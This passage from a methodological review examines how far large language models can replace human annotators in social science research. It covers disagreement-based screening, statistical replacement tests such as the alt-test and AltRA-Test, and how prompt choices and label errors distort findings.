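Here *p* is the share of models that answered "yes". If 11 of the 13 models answer "yes" and two answer "no", the result is 2 × 11/13 × 2/13 = 0.26, which is close to the average for texts the coders disagreed on. The average for the other texts is about 0.08, below the 0.14 that results when only one model differs from the rest.

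Specialists also had trouble agreeing on the texts that divided the models. Two specialists labelled 20 of the climate texts, and three others labelled 20 texts about fiscal policy in World Bank loans. Within each topic, specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. Crowd workers matched the specialists on 66% of the texts that divided the models, while the models and the doctoral students each matched them on about 56%. With only 20 of these texts, that reversal could be due to chance.

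General features of a text, such as rare words, hedging and negation, predicted very little of the disagreement. Human coders disagreed more on longer texts, but the link with length was uncertain for models. The disagreement seems to come from cases near the boundaries of a codebook's categories. A speaker from the Maldives told the UN that environmental damage threatened "the very survival of our people", and the coders had to decide whether a threat to survival is enough to make climate change a security issue. Members of parliament routinely thank and praise each other, which may or may not count as emotive rhetoric.

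Researchers can find difficult texts cheaply by running several models and having people read the texts on which the models disagree. Rerunning one model is less dependable. Over ten runs at a temperature of 1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts on which the coders disagreed and on 11% of the rest. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so rerunning it was almost no help in identifying ambiguous texts.

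Neither method finds texts on which every model makes the same mistake. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a small random sample, which can catch some of these texts.

### A clearer codebook

If unclear rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. The researchers tested this on memos and meeting records from Cold War crises, in which American officials advised their leaders. Coders had to decide whether a text was about the adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. With a revised codebook, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but Mistral 7B and the small Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly.

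Nakamura and colleagues attribute the improved agreement to clearer definitions and more explicit rules for mixed cases. But the definitions and rules they print for the two versions are nearly identical. The obvious difference is that the revision adds four example passages, two political and two military, which may explain most of the improvement. Practice may also have helped, since the coders were labelling the same texts again and one of them had written the revision.

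The crowd experiment avoids the practice problem because it randomly assigned ten workers to the old codebook and twelve to the new one. Alpha was 0.05 among workers using the old codebook and 0.36 among those using the new one. Agreement with the three coders was also higher with the new codebook, at 66% of texts compared with 60%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. This is good evidence that the revision made people more consistent on one task, but weaker evidence that it brought them closer to the labels the researchers wanted.

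### How far the equivalence holds

Nakamura and colleagues call people and models "observationally equivalent", meaning that patterns of agreement don't distinguish the two when both follow the same codebook. They see little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone.

The human benchmark was low, however. The researchers acknowledge that coders with no training or discussion probably agree less than a proper coding team would. Most of the 14 alphas were so low that social scientists would usually discard the data, and a model could therefore match these coders and still not be good enough for research. "Comparable" also overstates how well the weaker models did, since 0.47 is well below 0.61. The comparison uses averages over seven tasks, whereas a formal replacement test specifies in advance how well a model must do.

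A supplementary test partly answers the objection about the coders. It used three datasets with detailed codebooks and labels from the original projects. In one, six experts had sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. Their average alpha with each other was 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 0.44 with them. In another, four coders had looked for nostalgia in European manifestos. Their alpha with each other was 0.56, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5.5 and 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B with the same coders. This is probably the best evidence for equivalence, although some of these published labels may have been in the models' training data.

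Errors that people and models share are a harder problem because agreement rates don't reveal them. Suppose everyone gives the same wrong label to ten texts out of 100. Correcting those labels would raise everyone's accuracy by ten percentage points without changing how often any two annotators agree. In Törnberg's party test, most of the human annotators shared a misconception about the Down Syndrome message. A model that had learned the same stereotype would have agreed with them more than GPT-4 did but been less accurate.

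A model can also give the right label for a bad reason. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement with human coders establishes a model's reliability but not its construct validity, because the model may be relying on something that merely correlates with the concept. For example, a model that labeled every UN speech mentioning "survival" as climate security might agree with people on most speeches from small island states but mislabel speeches about the survival of a peace agreement.

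### When the label depends on who is judging

People may understand a codebook perfectly well and still disagree about whether a comment is offensive, because their reactions depend on who they are and what they have experienced. A model's labels also depend on the concept of offensiveness it learned in training.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports an experiment with nine models and five datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition of toxicity or hate speech. For example, telling another player "you are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models labelled more accurately when the two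 were closer, but signs that a model had memorised the texts didn't predict better performance.

Better instructions corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong at first, and mistakes made with high confidence were especially hard to fix. The models still followed the definitions they were given, labeling fewer comments as toxic under a narrower definition and more under a broader one, even when the researchers deliberately supplied a definition meant for a different task. They were about as confident with the wrong definition as with the right one, so their confidence scores would not have revealed the error.

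The 34.8% figure probably understates how much instructions can help, since some of the "mistakes" may have been errors in the human labels, which a better prompt shouldn't reproduce. It also doesn't account for any correct labels that the new prompt changed to incorrect ones.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested whether models changed their labels when told to adopt different identities. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube and gave 17 models six possible labels, including "harassment", "violence" and "not hateful". One comment demanded that a man called Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB, Bangladesh's cricket board. The researchers told a model that it was, for instance, a female annotator, then repeated the task with a male identity. They counted any change in the label as bias.

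They report widespread bias of this kind and poor labels overall. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had an F1 of 42.4% and a kappa of 0.42 under the identity "politician". Larger models weren't reliably better than small ones. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may be out of date. They still show that results for English political texts were of little use for predicting how well models would label hate speech in Bangla at the time.

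This definition of bias is debatable, because if women and men judge some comments differently, a model that adopts a woman's viewpoint should change some of its labels. A model that ignored the identity would pass this part of the test but be useless for studying such differences. A better test would compare the model's changes with the differences between actual female and male annotators.

A model may be more useful for estimating what a group thinks on average. Suppose a group rates a comment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive), and the ratings have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. One randomly chosen member is typically about a point away from the group's average. A model that is always half a point off is closer, despite its consistent bias. The average of *n* members' ratings has a typical error of 1 ÷ √*n*, so averaging four people's ratings would match the model's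 accuracy, and averaging five would exceed it.

The political science data fit this pattern, although the coders were three doctoral students rather than a social group. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the models' alpha was about 0.08 higher when measured against the coders' majority label than against individual coders on average.

A model can predict the average answer without predicting how individual people answer. If 60% of readers find a comment harmless and 40% find it abusive, a model that answers "harmless" matches the majority but leaves out the view of the minority, who may be the people the comment is about. Models also do worse when opinion is divided. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 45,983 answers from a panel of leading economists. The models usually leaned the same way as the panel's consensus but were less accurate on questions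 that divided the economists. A researcher who wants to know how far groups differ still needs labels from people in those groups.

### Whether human labels should remain the standard

If people make as many mistakes as models, it is hard to justify counting every mismatch as a model error. *AI and Research Methods* (2026) describes human-coded gold standards as becoming "less secure" as models match or exceed people on some tasks, which makes construct validity more important. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers ask whether a text has one defensible label before deciding whether the person or the model mislabeled it. For texts that stay ambiguous, they calculate a range of possible results instead of forcing a single label.

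They also cite the political scientists James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling among those who doubt that human labels should automatically count as correct. The pair's 2026 working paper is titled *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. In an earlier talk, *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (Bisbee and Spirling, 2025), the two still told researchers to obtain a gold-standard sample, but allowed them to get it from a leading model instead of from people. This is cheap and can reveal where a weaker model falls short, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

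The econometric paper *Large Language Models* sets a stricter requirement. Before estimating anything from a model's labels, researchers must account for the model's errors using measurements of the concept made without a language model, which in practice are usually human labels. The paper assumes that such measurements are possible, even if expensive.

Even evidence in favour of models tends to depend on human labels. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) found GPT accurate across many subjects by testing it on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already annotated.

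Imperfect human labels can still be a useful check on a model if they are independent of it, because the two are then less likely to make the same errors. Independence has become harder to guarantee, at least on crowd platforms, where by one 2023 estimate 33% to 46% of workers used language models for a task.

### Reconstructing a text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a check that needs no human labels, based on the idea that a good label should help a model write something similar to the original text.

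Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as "negative". The model then writes 100 new negative passages, following instructions about subject, style and length. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researcher calculates how similar the original is to the new passages. The similarities among the new passages show what range to expect if the label is right. The label fails if the original's score is in the bottom 5% of that range.

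Hansen adds two conditions to prevent the model from approving its own mistakes. The model must assign the intended label to at least 90% of the passages it has written. Passages written for different labels must also be distinguishable. If either condition fails, the test is inconclusive.

For the bank's passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met both conditions, but the label "negative" passed only narrowly, with a similarity of 0.623 against a cutoff of 0.620. The model's negative and neutral passages had an average similarity of 0.596 to each other, so most of the score came from their shared subject and style, and the label made only a small difference.

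The test caught some bad labels, including the model's claim that the bank passage discussed investments and a single sentiment label for a sarcastic Reddit conversation. It also showed that some scales were too fine. When Claude labeled passages it had written to be "mostly negative", it chose that label only 5% to 7% of the time. But the test can also reject sensible labels, such as "technological developments" for an earnings call that discussed new technology.

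Hansen then compared the method with human labels for sentences from financial news. Five to eight people, mostly master's students, had marked each sentence as positive, neutral or negative for investors. On sentences where the people had all agreed, 92% of Claude's labels matched theirs and 82% passed Hansen's test. On sentences with low human agreement, 65% matched and 68% passed. Whenever Claude and the people disagreed, the people had chosen "neutral", and Claude had mostly chosen "positive". About half of those positive labels passed the test.

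Hansen suggests that in such cases Claude recognised economic meaning that people had missed. Claude may just as well have read too much into routine company news. The test can't distinguish the two, because Claude's idea of "positive" shaped both the label and the new sentences. The prompt for those sentences also included the original as a guide to topic and style. Later share price movements would have been a more independent check, since the codebook defined sentiment by its likely effect on the share price.

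Hansen acknowledges that two opposite errors could cancel out. A model that swapped "positive" and "negative" both when labelling texts and when writing them could pass every part of the test. The conditions do catch a model that errs in only one direction, for example by writing positive texts whichever label it is given. A complete reversal is unlikely, as Hansen argues, but a model could plausibly misunderstand a concept in a consistent way. If it used its own definition of toxicity for both labelling and writing, it could pass while ignoring the researcher's definition, which is the problem that Casanova and colleagues found. For hate speech, it may be impossible to run the test, since a model that recognises hate speech may refuse to write any.

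## Statistical tests for replacing a human annotator

Researchers who know how often a model agrees with people must still decide whether to use it. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have proposed statistical tests that give a yes-or-no answer. The tests require a small sample of items labelled by several people, whose disagreement with one another sets the standard for the model.

### Why no fixed score settles the question

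No single accuracy or kappa can serve as a pass mark, because the score a competent person would get varies by task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. In one dataset, crowd workers had sorted pairs of words, such as "shark" and "sharp", into 16 kinds of relation. GPT-4o matched the majority label for only 38% of the pairs but passed the replacement test, since any two workers agreed only 33% of the time. In another, experts had picked the better of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o failed there despite matching the majority 68% of the time, so a pass mark of 50% would have reversed both results.

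The same is true of kappa. A model with a kappa of 0.4 against each of three people could be the worst of the four annotators or the best, depending on how well the people agree with each other.

### The alt-test

Calderon and colleagues call their procedure the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. It needs at least three annotators, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. The researcher then goes through these steps:

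1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, score the model's label and the absent annotator's label by how well each fits the labels of the remaining people. With categories, the score is the share of those people who chose the same label. With numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from their ratings.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model fits at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator fits at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
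4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. If it is significantly higher, the model wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of annotators the model beat. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Step 4 is a non-inferiority test, which checks that the model is not worse than the annotator by more than the margin. The correction in step 5 is necessary because a model compared with many annotators will beat some of them by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false at or below 5% even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the same people appear in all of them.

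### One comparison on 100 items

Suppose three people have labelled 100 items and the researcher sets one annotator's labels aside. The model's label fits the other two people's labels better on 12 items, the set-aside annotator's label fits better on 10, and they tie on 78. The model does at least as well as the annotator on 90% of items (12 + 78), and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 88% (10 + 78).

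The test uses the annotator's share minus the model's, *d* = 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. Each item contributes −1 (the model fits better), +1 (the annotator does) or 0 (a tie), which gives a standard deviation *s* of 0.47. The test statistic is

*t* = (*d* − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

With ε = 0.1, *t* = (−0.02 − 0.1) ÷ 0.047, or about −2.5. The p-value is 0.006, below the strictest threshold the correction sets for three annotators (0.009), so the model wins this comparison. To pass, it must win at least one of the other two.

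With ε = 0, *t* is −0.4 and the p-value is 0.34, so the model doesn't win. A score of 12 to 10 is almost no evidence that the model is better than the annotator, but it is fairly good evidence that the model isn't worse by more than ten percentage points.

### What justifies the margin

The result in the example therefore depended on the margin, and a larger margin would let a clearly worse model pass. With ε = 0.2, a model that fit better on 6 items and worse on 16 would have a *t* of −2.2, and it would pass if it got the same result against a second annotator.

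Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin when replacing the annotators saves more money and effort: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students or trained workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They accept any value that a researcher can reasonably defend, based on considerations such as the consequences of mistakes and the importance of the labels to the study.

These considerations can conflict. A dermatologist's labels are expensive, which favours a large margin, but mistakes about skin lesions can be dangerous, which favours a small one. The suggested values give priority to cost. They are also based partly on which margins affected the results. Above 0.3, the four models in that analysis passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 they failed on almost every one. This shows the range in which the choice matters, but not how much error a particular study can tolerate.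 Since a researcher could usually find a value in this range that gives the result they want, a pass is much more convincing if they fixed ε before seeing the results.

Claiming that a model outperforms people requires setting ε = 0. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its winning rate can't exceed a third.

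### Results and a loophole

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed the alt-test with at least one type of prompt. Results also differed between questions about the same items. For images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about asymmetry and irregular borders. A researcher with several questions therefore needs to test the model on each one separately.

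The burden of proof is on the model, so it can fail the test just because the sample is too small, and failing doesn't prove that it is worse. With ε = 0.1, models typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass, about twice as many as with ε = 0.2.

Very uneven labels create the opposite problem. In a dataset of news summaries, experts rated consistency with the article from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of summaries. A program that always answered "5" without reading anything would tie or win on nearly all of these. Even if the annotator fit better on all of the other 11 in 100, *t* would be −2.9 with ε = 0.2, and the program would pass.

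Something close to this happened with Mistral 7B. Its ratings of the summaries correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, but it was the only one of the six models to assign "5" about as often as the experts did, and it passed the test on consistency. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving items with rare labels more weight, so that each label counts equally in the result.

### Testing the whole panel

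He, Leng and colleagues (2025) proposed a different procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. It replaces each annotator in turn with the model and recalculates the group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items and tests whether the average agreement stays within a margin above or below the all-human value. A low p-value supports equivalence. The model was equivalent to a person on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004), but the test did not establish equivalence on a dataset from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155).

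Because the test is two-sided, a model can fail by making the group more consistent. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate human variation, but a researcher who only wants good, inexpensive labels has no reason to reject a model for increasing agreement.

Both tests also require the same people to label all or many of the items. Crowdsourced datasets rarely meet this condition. One hate speech dataset has 7,912 annotators who each labelled about six of the items in the sample. Many datasets don't record who gave which label.

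Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. All three creators of the alt-test worked on the new version, AltRA-Test, which needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone. It builds two panels many times over:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of the three labels with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
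4. Calculate alpha for both panels, subtract the human value from the mixed value, and add a margin.

The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. Because the test replaces a different person's label on each item, it compares the model with a typical member of the pool.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. For panels of three it is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

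so the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. If they reach 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. (For larger panels the margin shrinks, because one label then has less influence on alpha.)

Calderon and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for the alt-test, recommending a smaller margin when annotators are unreliable. Omar and colleagues argue that agreement will fluctuate more in subjective tasks because some disagreement is natural. But their approach makes the test most lenient where the human labels are worst.

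The factor of 0.1 comes from simulations with known true labels and controlled error rates for the people and the model. With 200 items, models that were better than the people passed 98% of the time and worse ones about 1%. With 100 items, the better models still passed 88% of the time. With yes-or-no labels, only 82% of better models passed, even with 200 items. At the same rate of false passes, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than either older test. In most of these simulations, however, people and models made the same kinds of random mistakes, which real models may not do.

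### Eighteen models on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model can process every medium, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, the model passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). When each model could use its best prompt for each dataset, it passed in 95 (47.3%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck. A researcher who picks a prompt this way should run the final test on new items.

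Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on which model was used. On five datasets in the table, either every model or no model passed with the default prompt.

| Task | Alpha among people | Margin | Highest alpha with a model's label | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 11 of 11 |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 of 11 |
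| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0 of 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0 of 11 |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0 of 10 |

High agreement among people didn't guarantee that models would do well. The three annotators of the loneliness texts agreed almost perfectly, yet replacing one of their labels with a model's reduced alpha to 0.61 at best. The result for the captions was much closer, but a loss of 0.02 was still enough to fail. On hate speech, the best model was within the margin on average, but the uncertainty was too large for it to pass.

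Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 3 12B, an open model small enough to run locally, each passed on 8 of 17. But on five datasets, mostly comparisons of AI-generated images, speech or video, the human annotators' alpha was below 0.2, a range in which Omar and colleagues advise against using the test. Three of Gemini's four failures (persuasion, loneliness and image captions) were outside these five datasets, so four or five of its passes came from them. On the other 15, it passed 11 or 12 times.

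One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against true labels. It consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as animals and vehicles, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

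This is the best direct evidence that the test works on real data, but the task was easy because each photograph has a definite right answer that people rarely get wrong. The 45 combinations also come from only ten models. The check can't show how the test performs on sarcasm or persuasiveness, where nobody has the true labels.

AltRA-Test and the alt-test sometimes disagree. Omar and colleagues ran both on nine datasets, and the tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset of ironic texts, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test. Without true labels, we can't tell which results were right, so researchers should report which test they used and with what margin.

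### What a pass does not show

Passing the test doesn't show that the human labels contain any useful information. If one member of a panel of three labels at random, two of the three pairs involve that member, so alpha falls by about two thirds. When the human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, ten times the margin. When it is 0.05, it falls by only about 0.03, which is within the margin of almost 0.10, so random labels can pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when the human alpha was below 0.05, and never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still far below the usual minimum of 0.667 in social science.

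The alt-test has a similar weakness, since a researcher could make a model look good by deliberately recruiting careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask researchers to describe their annotators and report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

A model can also pass despite sharing people's errors, since shared errors don't lower agreement. A model that avoids these errors agrees with people less. When Omar and colleagues gave only the simulated people a tendency towards particular wrong answers, the share of better models that passed AltRA-Test fell to 91%. The alt-test was affected more, with 18% of the worse models passing it.

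Using these tests to replace annotators can also remove minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under the alt-test always gives the majority label. In simulations of AltRA-Test with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes when it made more mistakes than the human annotators. A model that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely passed.

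Researchers who care about particular groups can run the test within each one. The dataset on chatbot safety has 123 annotators, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. These results show that a pooled pass doesn't guarantee a pass in each group. They are weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx people find unsafe, because all of the failures were narrow and a model tested 13 times will sometimes fail once by chance.

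There is also a gap between what the tests measure and what researchers usually do next. Both tests compare the model with one person, but researchers often want it to replace a whole panel. Suppose three people each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make independent mistakes. Their majority label is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time is as good as any one of them and could well pass. If it then labels the remaining texts alone, accuracy is ten points lower than the panel's would have been.

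### Agreement between models as a cheaper screen

If three people each label 100 items, the test needs 300 labels, which cost $100 at a minute per label and $20 an hour. Expert labels can cost far more, so it helps to know in advance which tasks are hopeless.

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, suggest first checking whether different models agree with each other, which requires hardly any human labels. They compared six models with people on ten tasks, such as rating summaries of computer code. Across the tasks, agreement among the three best models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) correlated at 0.65 with agreement between those models and people. They propose an agreement score (alpha) of 0.5 among models as the threshold for replacing one human label per item, but caution that it may not suit other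 tasks.

Checking agreement among the models correctly identified one clear failure. When two people judged whether changes to a program resolved warnings from an automatic error checker, their agreement (alpha) was 0.80. Alpha was only 0.12 among the models and 0.15 between the models and the people. A researcher who saw the 0.12 could have dropped the idea of using models before paying any human annotators.

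High agreement among models is less informative, because they may make the same mistakes. When judging whether a code summary contained only necessary information, the models had an alpha of 0.74 with each other but 0.21 with people, whose alpha with each other was only 0.24. When judging whether two summaries were similar, the models again cleared the threshold, with an alpha of 0.68, but their alpha with people was 0.44, compared with 0.64 among people.

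Ahmed and colleagues concluded that a model could safely replace one person on seven of the ten tasks, because the replacement didn't significantly change agreement. This standard is weaker than a non-inferiority test. One of the seven tasks had only 40 items, so even a considerable loss of agreement might not have been statistically significant. Ahmed and colleagues also warn against replacing more than one person per item. Models readily agree with each other, so a panel with two models can look more reliable than the all-human panel it replaced while measuring something else.

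## How the choice of prompt and model changes labels and findings

Before labelling anything, a researcher has to pick a model, write a prompt, set a temperature and decide whether to include examples. Several options are usually defensible, and they don't all produce the same labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* distinguishes variation between repeated runs, between prompts and between models. Variation between runs is the easiest to control, and variation between prompts or models can change what a study finds.

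### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 234 texts from German-language websites was news. Reiss tried ten versions of the instructions at two temperatures, 0.25 and 1, and repeated every combination ten times, producing 46,800 answers. The experiment measured only the consistency of the answers and didn't compare them with human labels.

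Repeated runs agreed almost perfectly at the lower temperature, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. At the higher temperature, alpha for single runs was below the usual standard of 0.8, but taking the majority answer from five runs raised it to 0.85.

Changing one word lowered agreement more. Two prompts were identical except that one asked the model to "classify" the text and the other to "rate" it, a difference a human annotator would hardly notice. Alpha between them never exceeded 0.6, even when Reiss took the majority answer from ten runs of each. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single runs averaged 0.43 and fell as low as 0.24. Some of those pairs differed in more than wording, because one of the ten instructions was adapted from the full codebook and the other nine were much shorter.

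Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calls this kind of consistency inter-prompt reliability. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and gave them to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0. In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they needed, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, and worst when asked what kind of answer the person asking would expect.

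Both of those prompts listed the six categories without defining them. A codebook that distinguished "description" from "entity" would probably have narrowed the range.

The second task was to rate the truth of 1,200 statements from PolitiFact on a six-step scale. The labels varied much less between prompts, and Liu concludes that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge. But the measure of agreement may explain part of the difference. For the questions, two labels either matched or didn't. Liu's formula for ordered scales gives partial credit, so two ratings one step apart count as 80% agreement.

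Liu also combined prompts by majority vote. On the question task, voting over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and cut the spread in agreement by 90%. Ten prompts cost ten times as much as one, which is affordable with a cheap model. Voting removes the effects of particular wordings, but it would not correct a misunderstanding that all ten prompts produce.

### Why general advice about prompts fails

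*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested best-practice advice such as using a large model, giving it examples and asking it to reason step by step. The study used six open-weight models on four political science tasks, ranging from economic sentiment to the topics of party manifestos. It compared prompts with and without examples in three styles: a plain prompt, a prompt that gave the model a persona and one that asked for its reasoning. It also compared models of different sizes within three families.

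The main finding is that interactions between these choices, where the effect of one depends on another, mattered more than any choice alone. Suppose asking for reasoning raises one model's accuracy by six points and lowers another's by six. The average effect is zero, even though the request changes the accuracy of both models. In the experiments, personas and requests for reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the best model varied by task. Mid-sized models often matched or beat the largest ones in the same family.

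A prompt's success in one study is weak evidence that it will work in another, unless the model and the task are the same. McLaren and colleagues recommend settling the labelling instructions first, then testing several combinations against human labels. Researchers who revise the prompt during testing should keep a separate human-labelled sample for the final check.

### How label errors become wrong findings

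If a reworded prompt changes 5% of the labels, the effect on a study depends mostly on which labels change. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches by government politicians and 1,000 by the opposition, and wants to know which side attacks its rivals more often. A model finds every attack by the opposition and never flags a speech without an attack. But government politicians attack more politely, and the model misses a quarter of their attacks. The table shows what the researcher would find in four situations.

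| True share of attacks (government / opposition) | Share according to the model | Model's accuracy | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 15% / 20% | 97.5% | False positive (Type I): a difference appears where none exists |
| 24% / 18% | 18% / 18% | 97% | False negative (Type II): a real difference disappears |
| 40% / 35% | 30% / 35% | 95% | Wrong sign (Type S): the government seems to attack less, not more |
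| 16% / 20% | 12% / 20% | 98% | Wrong size (Type M): a gap of 4 points looks like 8 |

With 1,000 speeches on each side, every gap in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the researcher would have no warning. An accuracy of 95% or more would also look reassuring.

Errors that are equally common in both groups do less harm. If the model misses a share *m* of the attacks on each side and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless speeches on each side, then

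measured gap = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true gap

With *m* = 0.25 and *f* = 0, a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 4.5. Such errors can make a real difference too small to detect. On average, they don't create a difference where there is none, and they don't reverse one unless *m* + *f* is greater than 1.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same thing in a simulated drug study. Three imaginary annotators read the records of 10,000 patients and mark those that mention a bad reaction. The drug's true effect on the risk of a reaction is 1.0 on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression.

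| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 15% of all records | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

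### Thirteen million labels

Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens with real texts. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including several of the Zurich group's tasks on tweets and news. Eighteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one of two groups in a dataset, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on the original labels and another on a model's labels. They counted the conclusion as wrong if only one regression showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

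| Labels from | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

The false positive rate covers hypotheses for which the original labels showed no difference, and the next two columns cover those for which they did. The overall risk gives these two groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the first three columns. It would equal the share of wrong conclusions in a field where half of all hypotheses were true, so it doesn't mean that 31% of published findings based on model labels are wrong. The last column covers only effects for which the model labels gave the right sign and significance. Even for these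 effects, GPT-4o's estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

By this measure, the smallest models were hardly better than random labels, though they failed differently. Random labels rarely produced a false positive, because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26% suggests that its errors often differed between groups. Some of its "false" positives may also have been real differences that narrowly missed significance with the original labels.

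### What predicted a wrong conclusion

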